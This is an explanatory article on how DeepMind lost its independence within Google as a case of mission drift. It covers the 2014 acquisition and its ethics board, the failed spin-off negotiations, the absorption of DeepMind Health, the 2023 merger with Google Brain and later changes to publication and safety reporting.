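# How DeepMind lost its independence within Google, as a case of mission drift

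## What did Google promise when it bought DeepMind, and what became of the ethics board?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all kinds of intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, now builds the AI models in Google's products.

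Before they sold DeepMind, the founders asked for limits on how Google could use their technology and, above all, a say over AGI if the lab ever built it. What happened to those conditions makes DeepMind a possible case of mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its founding purpose, usually towards what brings in money.

Neither company has published the terms of the sale. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who talked to journalists, and from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's authorised biography of Hassabis. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Much of the story therefore comes from one of the parties to it.

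### The company and its purpose

Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had earlier designed video games, described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Suleyman had helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims.

Legg worried about the plan early on. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. The usual reasoning for starting a company to build AGI despite such fears was that somebody would build it anyway, so it had better be people who took the danger seriously.

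Hassabis took the same worry to Elon Musk, whom he met in 2012. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) writes that Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory and heard that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told Musk to add AI to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to watch what it did.

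DeepMind also raised money from investors, including the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became an early backer. In 2010 Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco house, hoping to win him over by talking about chess. Hassabis told The New York Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year, in a report carried by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023).

DeepMind was a company with shareholders and never a nonprofit, whereas management scholars mostly use "mission drift" for hybrid organisations, which pursue a social purpose and commercial income together. An example is a lender that makes small loans to poor people and funds itself from the interest. It can drift slowly towards richer customers, who borrow more and cost less to serve, without anyone deciding to abandon the poor.

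In *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014), Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair give the governing board much of the responsibility for preventing mission drift. The board has to keep the commercial goal from crowding out the social one. In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Yanfei Zhao treat drift as partly a matter of perception, because people compare what an organisation does with the image it has given of itself. They think departing from the mission is sometimes a useful adaptation.

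DeepMind fits the idea of mission drift awkwardly. Its founders described its purpose as good for everybody, but no legal form tied the company to that purpose, and its investors could reasonably expect a return. An organisation's stated purpose, the work its people do, and who has the final say can also change independently. A lab could keep its slogan, for example, while its researchers move over to advertising. The sale to Google left the researchers' work as it was but gave Google the power to decide what happened to their results. That change happened all at once rather than gradually, so it is hardly drift. The founders' conditions were an attempt to keep part of that power.

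### The sale of 2014

DeepMind needed money. By January 2014 its venture investors had gone back on funding commitments, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026), which quotes Hassabis as wanting to "get a shitload of computers and solve intelligence." Venture investors want their money back within several years, but nobody could say when AGI would arrive or what it would cost.

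Facebook also bid for DeepMind and offered more than Google did, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. At the time, Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* said it was unclear why Google's bid won.

When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, meant to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to block the deal. They spent an hour on a Skype call with Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles. Isaacson quotes Musk as arguing that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Musk and Page had quarrelled over whether it would matter if machines replaced people, and Page had accused Musk of favouring his own species.

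Hassabis sold to Page anyway. Mallaby treats Google's computers and its ability to fund research for decades as the main reason. According to the summary of the biography in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), the sale gave DeepMind a parent company with a steady flow of cash, and rival labs are still looking for the equivalent. The founders turned down a higher price, so they probably did not choose Google for their own financial gain. It is harder to tell how much the safety conditions mattered compared with the computers, since Google offered both.

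Reports differ on how much Google paid for DeepMind. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* gave $400 million, Mobile Marketing Magazine $500 million, and 24/7 Wall St. $650 million. Some of the difference may come from confusing pounds with dollars, since British newspapers reported £400 million, which was then worth roughly $650 million.

The ethics board is the best-documented condition of the sale, because the press reported it within days. According to the Center for Journalism Ethics, DeepMind stipulated the board and Google agreed. The founders have also said that Google agreed to let the lab stay in London as a separate operation and to keep the lab's technology out of weapons and surveillance.

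In early coverage, the Center for Journalism Ethics expected Google to fold DeepMind into its search group, but that did not happen. Three years later DeepMind was still a distinct subsidiary with its own accounts, though it had just moved into Google's new London offices, as VentureBeat reported.

The board's purpose was unclear even then. Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013, one of which, Boston Dynamics, held contracts with the US military. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity. Hassabis sounded relaxed in an early interview that 9to5Google reproduced, laughing that the lab was still playing Atari games, but he added that "we are on the first rungs of the ladder." The same article described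 the board as one that Hassabis was setting up inside Google, which made it weaker than a board that could overrule the company, a difference that later mattered.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

For five years, the public knew about the ethics board but not about any contract behind it. In March 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year leading up to the acquisition, citing an unnamed person familiar with the transaction.

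According to a passage quoted in 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the arrangement would keep Google from "unilaterally taking control" of DeepMind's intellectual property, and an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created." The same source said the concession was not cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

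If that is right, Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a lab and made the remarkable concession that it would not control AGI, the one invention the lab existed to make. Page may have thought AGI too distant to be worth arguing over, or he may have shared some of the founders' worries. No public evidence shows which.

The claim rests on one unnamed person, though, who both described the contract and vouched for its strength. Somebody close to the deal could well have had reasons to make it sound strong. *1843* did not establish who sat on the board, and 9to5Google reported only a rumour that all three founders were members. Other coverage made the story sound more certain than it was. Futurism said that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, but being members would not in itself have given them control. 9to5Google credited DeepMind with control in its headline, although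 its article said control lay with a board whose members nobody could name.

Even if the source was right on every point, the agreement would have two gaps. It covers only AGI, and somebody has to decide when a system counts as AGI. AI has improved in steps, with each system somewhat more general than the last, and Google could use every one of those systems in its products without triggering the agreement. In 2018, Google took over DeepMind's health work for its own new health division, and people close to the matter told *1843* that the move caused anger inside DeepMind. The reported agreement did not prevent the move, and its reported terms give no reason to think it should have.

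The other gap was that a board that included the founders might restrain Google but would do less to restrain the founders themselves. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship." Someone who feared that would want outsiders on the board, but outsiders brought another problem.

### The meeting at SpaceX

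Isaacson calls the body a "safety council" and says that Page agreed to create it with Musk as a member. It met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Musk left thinking the council was worthless. Isaacson says this was its only meeting, and Mallaby also describes a board that failed at its first attempt.

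Why the ethics board failed depends partly on when it met. Isaacson gives no date, but his order of events puts the meeting before May 2015. In his account, Musk found the board useless and therefore began hosting dinners about AI safety, met President Obama that May, and then turned to Sam Altman to found OpenAI. By this account, Google's failure to take oversight seriously helped create its biggest rival.

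Later accounts date the meeting to August 2015. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman had written to him on 25 May 2015 that if AGI was coming anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. By 24 June, Altman was proposing a five-person governing board for a new lab, with Musk and himself as members. If the August date is correct, Musk had already spent months discussing a competitor to DeepMind when he attended the meeting to oversee it, so disappointment with the meeting cannot have prompted those discussions.

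The August date seems more reliable, because Isaacson's account also gives a doubtful date for another event. He places Musk's quarrel with Page at a birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, but The New York Times, which spoke to two of the guests, dates the party to 2015.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with Hoffman among its donors, so at least two of the outsiders at the SpaceX meeting were backing a rival lab within months. It is hard to see how Google or DeepMind could have kept sharing sensitive research plans with them. The people who know and care enough about AGI to oversee a lab are also the most likely to start or fund another one. Musk also still feared DeepMind. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote to Brockman in February 2016, in an email that The Decoder quotes.

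### A board without names

For years, Google and DeepMind maintained that the ethics board existed but declined to say who was on it, and they did not announce that it had failed. Nature World News (2016) noted that Suleyman did not name the members in 2016, even though he had said he wanted to make the names public. VentureBeat reported that in 2017 DeepMind would not disclose what the board discussed either.

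Reports disagree on when the ethics board started. Nature World News, following Business Insider, reported that Google quietly created it in 2014. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), which drew on The Guardian, said that it convened in early 2016, later than any date given for the SpaceX meeting. Either The Guardian had the wrong date or another body, perhaps an internal one, took over the name after the outsiders left.

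In October 2017 DeepMind set up DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit whose similar name makes it easy to confuse with the ethics board. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) describes its aims as helping technologists put ethics into practice and helping society "anticipate and direct" the effects of AI. Its outside advisers, called Fellows, included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres.

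DeepMind was open about the unit in a way it never was about the board. It published the Fellows' names and a set of principles, and invited criticism. But the unit studied questions and funded research, and nothing in the announcement gave it power to stop a project, let alone decide what would happen to AGI. Legassick and Harding did not mention the ethics board. They did write that all uses of AI should stay under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes, so DeepMind's stated purpose had hardly changed since 2010.

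The timing drew some suspicion because months earlier it had come out that the Royal Free, a London hospital, had given DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients without their consent. VentureBeat noted a ruling that the partnership broke British privacy law. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch argued that DeepMind should name the members of its ethics board or at least explain why it would not, but DeepMind did neither. She also asked how a company that hoped to profit from AI could fund impartial research into AI ethics.

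In March 2019 Google announced a separate council of eight outside advisers on AI and published their names. The DeepMind board was still a secret, as Shead (2019) pointed out in the Forbes article *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council*. Google dissolved the new council within about a week, after employees objected to one of its members. Google may have concluded that naming people invites trouble, but it had already withheld the DeepMind names for five years.

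### Two accounts that do not fit

Shead's article and the *1843* story, published in the same month, leave it unclear how much power the ethics board had. *1843*'s source described it as a strong legal safeguard with control over the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make, but in Mallaby's and Isaacson's accounts, the board met once and achieved nothing.

Both accounts could be true. A contract can stay valid even if the body it relies on never meets. The founders may have held the legal power described in *1843* while the council of outsiders was a separate, looser arrangement. The source may also have exaggerated.

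The founders' own behaviour is probably the best evidence here, and it suggests that they did not think the 2014 terms were enough. In the years after the SpaceX meeting, they tried to win DeepMind a separate legal structure, which Google finally refused in 2021. At one point they sought a board split equally between DeepMind, Google's parent company Alphabet and independent members. They would have had less reason to spend years asking for this if they had believed they already had secure control over AGI, although they may also have wanted more than the agreement covered, such as a say over everything short of AGI.

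No public source shows whether the agreement is still in force. The reported terms apply to AGI that DeepMind creates, but since merging with Google Brain in 2023, DeepMind no longer builds its largest models separately from the rest of Google. Whether the agreement would cover a system built by the joint lab depends on the wording of the contract, which neither company has released.

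## How did DeepMind try to become independent, and why did Google refuse?

In August 2015, probably the same month that the ethics board met at SpaceX, Google announced that it would become part of a new holding company, Alphabet. Alphabet would also own semi-independent companies, called "bets", in fields such as life sciences and, before long, self-driving cars. DeepMind's founders thought that if a car project could have its own board, perhaps an AI lab could too. That seemed a better safeguard than an ethics board of outsiders that had met once.

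The talks that followed, which DeepMind code-named Project Mario, lasted until 2021. Neither company has published the draft agreements, so the story comes mainly from two writers. Mallaby tells it in his biography, which he wrote with Hassabis's help. Parmy Olson broke the news of the talks in The Wall Street Journal and wrote about them again in *Supremacy* (2024), a book about the rivalry between Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI. She also described them on the podcast Keen On America.

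### Term sheets and a threat to leave

Olson says the founders wanted to protect a future AGI from control by a single corporation. They proposed a "3-3-3" board for a separate DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent ones. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either side would have needed two of the three independent votes for a majority, so control would have depended largely on who chose the independent members and who could replace them.

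According to Mallaby, Larry Page, then chief executive of Alphabet, agreed on a term sheet with the founders in 2016. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract, and is usually not binding. Page was the founders' best ally. Olson told Keen On America that Page's father had been a computer scientist who worked on AI, and that Page gave DeepMind a lot of independence because he trusted Hassabis.

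But Sundar Pichai had replaced Page as head of Google, and in November 2016 Pichai and David Drummond, Alphabet's top lawyer, objected to the plan. People familiar with the talks have said that Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief, also opposed a spin-off. By their account, Alphabet's executives argued that AI was too strategically important to let go. The executives also thought DeepMind was poorly suited to be a separate company because Google was its only customer, while Waymo, the self-driving car business, could expect many kinds of customers.

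These people remember Alphabet's executives telling Hassabis that a spin-off was out of the question. In Olson's account, the founders were told they could have one. Page was probably willing to give up a company that the executives around him expected to need.

The founders then made plans to leave Google. They wanted to raise $5 billion, and Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, as Axios reports from Mallaby's book. Hoffman was already a donor to OpenAI, a rival lab.

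It is unclear what the founders could have taken with them. Alphabet owned DeepMind, including its patents, and the researchers' employment contracts could slow down anyone who wanted to follow Hassabis to a new company. A breakaway lab might have had to start again without DeepMind's code, and perhaps without the right to use some of the inventions its researchers had made there.

The founders' bargaining power came from their researchers. Before the sale, according to Olson, big technology companies were offering DeepMind's scientists two or three times what DeepMind could pay. Some former employees had already gone to OpenAI, partly because they thought a nonprofit was a safer place to develop AI than Alphabet. If Hassabis had left with a hundred people, Google would have kept the patents but lost much of what it had paid for. Neither side could get what it wanted without the other's consent,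 which helps explain why the talks lasted so long.

Pichai proposed splitting the company. Any split would have meant deciding which researchers went where, and Google had an obvious interest in keeping the ones whose work improved its products.

In June 2017 the founders told their staff that DeepMind was going to break away. Olson says they flew everyone to a retreat in Scotland to announce it. This was a gamble, because they had no binding contract and were promising something that only Alphabet could grant. The announcement may have put pressure on Google, since backing out would now upset the researchers it most needed to keep. In Mallaby's account, a reversal followed.

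The talks resumed, and in 2018 they produced a second term sheet with far more money. Google would fund the new organisation with $15 billion over ten years, which Olson describes as "a kind of endowment." She says Google signed the term sheet.

That comes to $1.5 billion a year. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019. The Verge put the 2019 loss at around $660 million in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, so the yearly payment would have been more than twice that loss. Google presumably expected something in return, such as continued use of the lab's research. But it had agreed on paper to pay for DeepMind's independence, so it seems unlikely that it was simply giving the founders false hope.

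### A company without shareholders

The founders called their proposed organisation a "global interest company", though Olson remembered the name on the podcast as "general interest corporation". A charter would bind it to its purpose. They looked to a legal form common among British charities, the company limited by guarantee.

The shareholders of an ordinary company can dismiss its directors and rewrite its constitution, and Alphabet held all of DeepMind's shares. If DeepMind had remained an ordinary subsidiary, Alphabet could therefore have abolished a 3-3-3 board whenever it wanted, unless a separate contract prevented it.

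A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can gain control by buying shares. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails, and members usually receive no dividends. The company's constitution sets out who can be a member and what the company is for. If that purpose is something other than the members' own benefit, British law requires the directors to pursue it.

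Suppose Google wanted to use a new DeepMind system in its advertising business, but the lab thought the system was unsafe. Under the existing arrangement, Alphabet could replace the directors until it found some who agreed. In a company limited by guarantee, it would have needed to win a vote or have a contractual right to use the system. Alphabet could still have kept a good deal of power through its board seats or conditions on funding, so the details of the charter would have mattered at least as much as the legal form.

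The founders wanted very senior former politicians on the board and, according to Olson, were reaching out to people like Al Gore and Barack Obama. Google would have found it awkward to ignore such famous directors, although fame does little to qualify someone to judge whether an AI system is safe.

The larger weakness was that the endowment of $15 billion over ten years, which looked generous in 2018, would have fallen short within a few years. DeepMind's British filings show operating expenses of more than $9.6 billion in the five years to 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year. A company without shares also cannot sell any to raise more money.

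OpenAI had the same problem. It started as a nonprofit, found it could not raise enough in donations, and in 2019 set up a for-profit arm that took $1 billion from Microsoft. An independent DeepMind might well have ended up like this too, legally free but reliant on one big company for its computers. Olson argues that the cost of building AGI pushed both labs towards the technology giants, whatever their founders intended.

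### The refusal of 2021

Over the following years Hassabis lost two people who had helped his case. DeepMind removed Suleyman from management after allegations of bullying, and he later became a vice-president at Google in California. In December 2019 Page stepped down, and Pichai, who had objected to the plan three years earlier, took over Alphabet as well as Google.

During the pandemic, Google told Hassabis that it would not let DeepMind go and would instead tie it more closely to the company. Olson does not know who delivered the message, though she assumes it was Pichai. Hassabis told the staff on a video call in April, most likely in 2021. In 2024 Olson could not remember whether the call was in 2020 or 2021, but she had reported in May 2021 that the talks ended late the previous month. She says the vast majority of the staff were very disappointed.

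The options DeepMind's leaders proposed included a partial spin-out and the nonprofit-like structure, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of Olson's article. Google answered that the nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money it had already put into DeepMind.

Taken literally, this is a weak reason. Google had already spent the money, whether DeepMind stayed or left, and in 2018 it had been willing to promise much more. The losses are not a very good guide either. DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, so the size of its reported losses depended partly on what Alphabet chose to pay for the lab's work.

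Google more likely meant that it did not want to give up what it expected to earn from DeepMind. Since 2018, Page had left and AI had been becoming more valuable. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject, and DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins. Nobody at Google has publicly explained which of these changes, if any, affected its decision.

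DeepMind's public reply did not acknowledge a dispute. A spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years, and that it had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. The plan to raise $5 billion and leave is hard to reconcile with exploring structures within Alphabet. DeepMind did have autonomy in its day-to-day research, but the founders had been asking for control over what happened to the results.

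DeepMind ended up with oversight by Google's own executives. Olson reported that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review its work, and she identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes the council as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. It ranks above the product teams and specialist reviewers and handles the hardest cases, those likely to set a precedent. It applies Google's AI Principles, a charter the company wrote for itself in 2018.

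The council did sometimes hold Google back, at a commercial cost. In 2018 it backed a proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition software until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. In 2021 it decided that research on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch one without a full review.

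But the council was nearly the opposite of what the founders had asked for. They had wanted outsiders to have the deciding votes so that no single company would control AGI, and Google gave them a committee of its own managers. An executive on that committee might vote against a product on ethical grounds, but was unlikely to vote for Google to give up control of its most valuable technology.

Google was making its case for reviewing itself at a bad time. Olson told Keen On America that Google had fired researchers who warned about ethical problems in large language models. In Google's milder account, "a prominent researcher left" and the company then made its process for reviewing research more consistent and transparent. Google was also expanding its responsible AI team to 200 people, who could advise and investigate but were themselves Google employees.

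### Was Google wrong to refuse?

Google had good reasons to refuse. Its leaders believed the company's future lay in AI and could see that the technology would eventually affect search, which brought in most of its money. Few companies would hand their most promising research group to a board they did not control and fund it for ten years. DeepMind's founders had also chosen to sell to Google. Google owed them whatever it had agreed to in 2014, but the reported terms did not promise a separate company.

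Outside directors might also have had their own interests. A former politician might care about reputation, and a technology investor might hold shares in a competitor. Google had already seen this with Musk and Hoffman. The founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, had a personal interest too, because independence would have given them more freedom and power as well as protecting AGI from Google.

Google's other experience with outsiders was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of 2019. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed among the members the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year and offer views on problems such as facial recognition.

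Google scrapped the council after a week. The "anti-LGBTQ appointment" that employees objected to also prompted a resignation, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. Google then added a note to the top of its announcement, saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board."

The fight over who should sit on a council that could only give advice counts in Google's favour, because people would surely fight harder over one that controlled AGI. But Google had chosen all eight members itself, and it could abolish the council with a few sentences on a blog because the council had no legal standing. The founders wanted a company limited by guarantee to prevent that. Outside oversight may well be quarrelsome and slow, but Google's week-long attempt is weak evidence of how a board with legal protection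 would have coped.

OpenAI's nonprofit board is a better test, since it had the legal power that the 2019 council lacked. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Their legal power to dismiss him did not let them keep employees from quitting in response.

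The same thing could have happened at an independent DeepMind. Researchers gave the founders their strongest leverage against Google, and would have given them just as much against the three independent directors if those directors had ever tried to overrule Hassabis.

### Trust instead of structure

Hassabis later came to a similar conclusion. According to Mallaby, he now thinks that safety does not come from governance structures, and that he can do more by earning trust inside Google and using the influence this brings.

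His experience supports the first half of that. The ethics board accomplished nothing, the outside panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work ended when Google took over that work, and years of effort by lawyers and bankers produced two term sheets but no independent company. An executive whom Pichai trusts can argue against a bad decision before Google makes it, whereas a board that meets a few times a year may hear about it only afterwards. But Hassabis reached this view after Google had turned him down, and it is easier to accept than the idea that DeepMind lost something it needed.

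But this kind of influence depends on Hassabis keeping his job, on Pichai or a successor continuing to listen, and on Hassabis not changing his mind under commercial pressure. A charter would have bound later leaders too. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, and the lab's new head reports to Pichai (Fortune, 2026).

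Two people told Albergotti that nobody forced Hassabis out (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026). Even so, several engineers fear that without him the barrier between DeepMind and the rest of Google is breaking down, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

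Hassabis still supports some formal rules. In July 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government to oversee every company that builds the most advanced AI models, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He seems to have more faith in rules that would bind both Google and its rivals than in structures that a company sets up to restrain itself.

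## How did DeepMind become the maker of Google's AI products?

The first part of DeepMind that Google absorbed was DeepMind Health, which Suleyman had set up in February 2016 to build software for British hospitals. Google took it over while the founders were still negotiating for independence, even though Suleyman had promised that patients' data would stay away from Google and had appointed a panel of outsiders to watch over the work.

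### DeepMind Health

The division's main product was Streams, a phone app for doctors and nurses. Its first users worked at the Royal Free, the London hospital that had broken privacy law by sharing its records with DeepMind. Streams warned them of acute kidney injury, which is sudden, has few early symptoms and shows up mainly in blood tests. Doctors with hundreds of results to read can be slow to notice a worrying one, so the app sent it to their phones. It used a standard National Health Service formula and no AI, although DeepMind hoped to add some later. According to Hodson's *1843* article *DeepMind and Google*, which also revealed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, DeepMind would earn a fee tied to performance.

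Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services." The Independent Review Panel was meant to check such promises. Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense. Hetan Shah, the head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies should do the same. Unlike DeepMind's ethics board, the panel had named members and published its findings.

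In its second annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far the division could "insulate itself against Alphabet" if Alphabet ordered it to break a promise. The panel urged DeepMind to find ways to make its commitments hold even if its leaders or owners changed their minds. It also noted that a breast-screening project would use Google's cloud service, which might lead some people to think DeepMind was already breaking its word.

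The panel could publish a warning like this but could not make DeepMind act on it. It also did not fully control its own membership, because DeepMind's head of applied AI, the post Suleyman held, had the final say on new reviewers.

Several people told Hodson that one member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, thought it offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members could speak openly while company directors owe a duty of confidentiality.

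As Huppert said, the panel could speak freely, and it used that freedom to identify the main danger in advance. But the panel had no power to do anything about that danger, as Bracken said. Even a director's powers might not have been enough against an owner like Alphabet.

On 13 November 2018, five months after the panel's warning, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) called the move a major milestone and said that one reason for selling to Google had been to bring DeepMind's breakthroughs to far more people. It also said the hospitals would keep strict control of their patients' data.

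This seems to have broken Suleyman's promise, at least if the promise is read literally. He had ruled out any association with Google, and it is hard to see how patient data could avoid being "associated" with Google once Streams became a Google service. DeepMind replied to Hodson that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. If so, DeepMind kept the part of the promise that probably mattered most to patients, though this was a narrower commitment than the one Suleyman had made.

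In April 2019, Google closed the review panel monitoring DeepMind Health and scrapped its own council of outside advisers. Panel members had questioned their access to information and whether DeepMind could stay independent, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. DeepMind Health finished moving to Google that September.

### The merger with Google Brain

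Streams was a side project, and Google left DeepMind's main research group separate for several more years. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red", fearing that people would ask a chatbot instead of using its search engine. According to a summary in TBPN Digest (2026) of an interview with Mallaby, he was pitching his biography to Hassabis the week ChatGPT went viral, and Hassabis told him, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard."

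This was awkward for Google, whose own researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT runs on. Alphabet was also paying for two large AI labs, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California. On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind. He said one team backed by Google's computers would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*.

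Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai but no longer managing large teams. The rest of Google Research, including its work on quantum computing and health, went to another executive, James Manyika.

Alphabet had prepared for the change two months earlier, when it stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets". It began reporting the lab under corporate costs because other parts of the company were now using DeepMind's technology. The founders had hoped in 2015 that being an Other Bet would lead to a board of their own, but by 2023 DeepMind had neither the board nor the status.

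Hassabis personally gained a great deal from the merger. He had run a London lab that people inside Google saw as working on ideas with no direct use in its products. Now he also led Google Brain's researchers, and his lab would build Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. If safety depends on influence inside Google, as Hassabis came to argue, the merger put him in a much better position to protect it. But he was now responsible for a product that Google needed quickly. Some Google employees had already told Bloomberg that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

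### What changed in the lab

In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer says of colleagues who joined DeepMind before 2023 expecting a research lab, "Suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The article also cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its protein-structure system, over the previous year. Some went to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, so the reassignments were only partly a move from science to products.

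DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the lab had tightened its internal review of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look bad and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News's *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

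DeepMind was never entirely open, though. In 2019, Hodson's sources complained that they had to battle through layers of approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind's concern then was that talk of AGI might scare the public, but by 2025 its reported motive was to keep useful techniques from competitors. The dangers of AI might give a lab good reasons to withhold some results, but they don't easily justify hiding a product's weaknesses.

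Competition also affected what DeepMind told the public about safety. At a 2024 summit on AI safety, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had helped to test them. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page version about three weeks after the release.

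According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, Google then added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them. Longer technical reports published by June did not name them either.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers of Gemini 2.5 had included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. Testing after release can still find problems, but the public is already using the model.

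Google had labelled the March version a preview, which left room to argue that the real release came later. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. This definition seems sensible, because calling a dangerous model a preview would not make it safer.

Google's ownership of DeepMind does not fully explain the late report. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. An independent DeepMind, competing with the same rivals, might have done no better.

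### Who left, and where they went

Nolan's article on the lab's staff uses data from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers and engineers through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 researchers and engineers joined DeepMind for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1 and OpenAI's was 5.7 to 1. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%.

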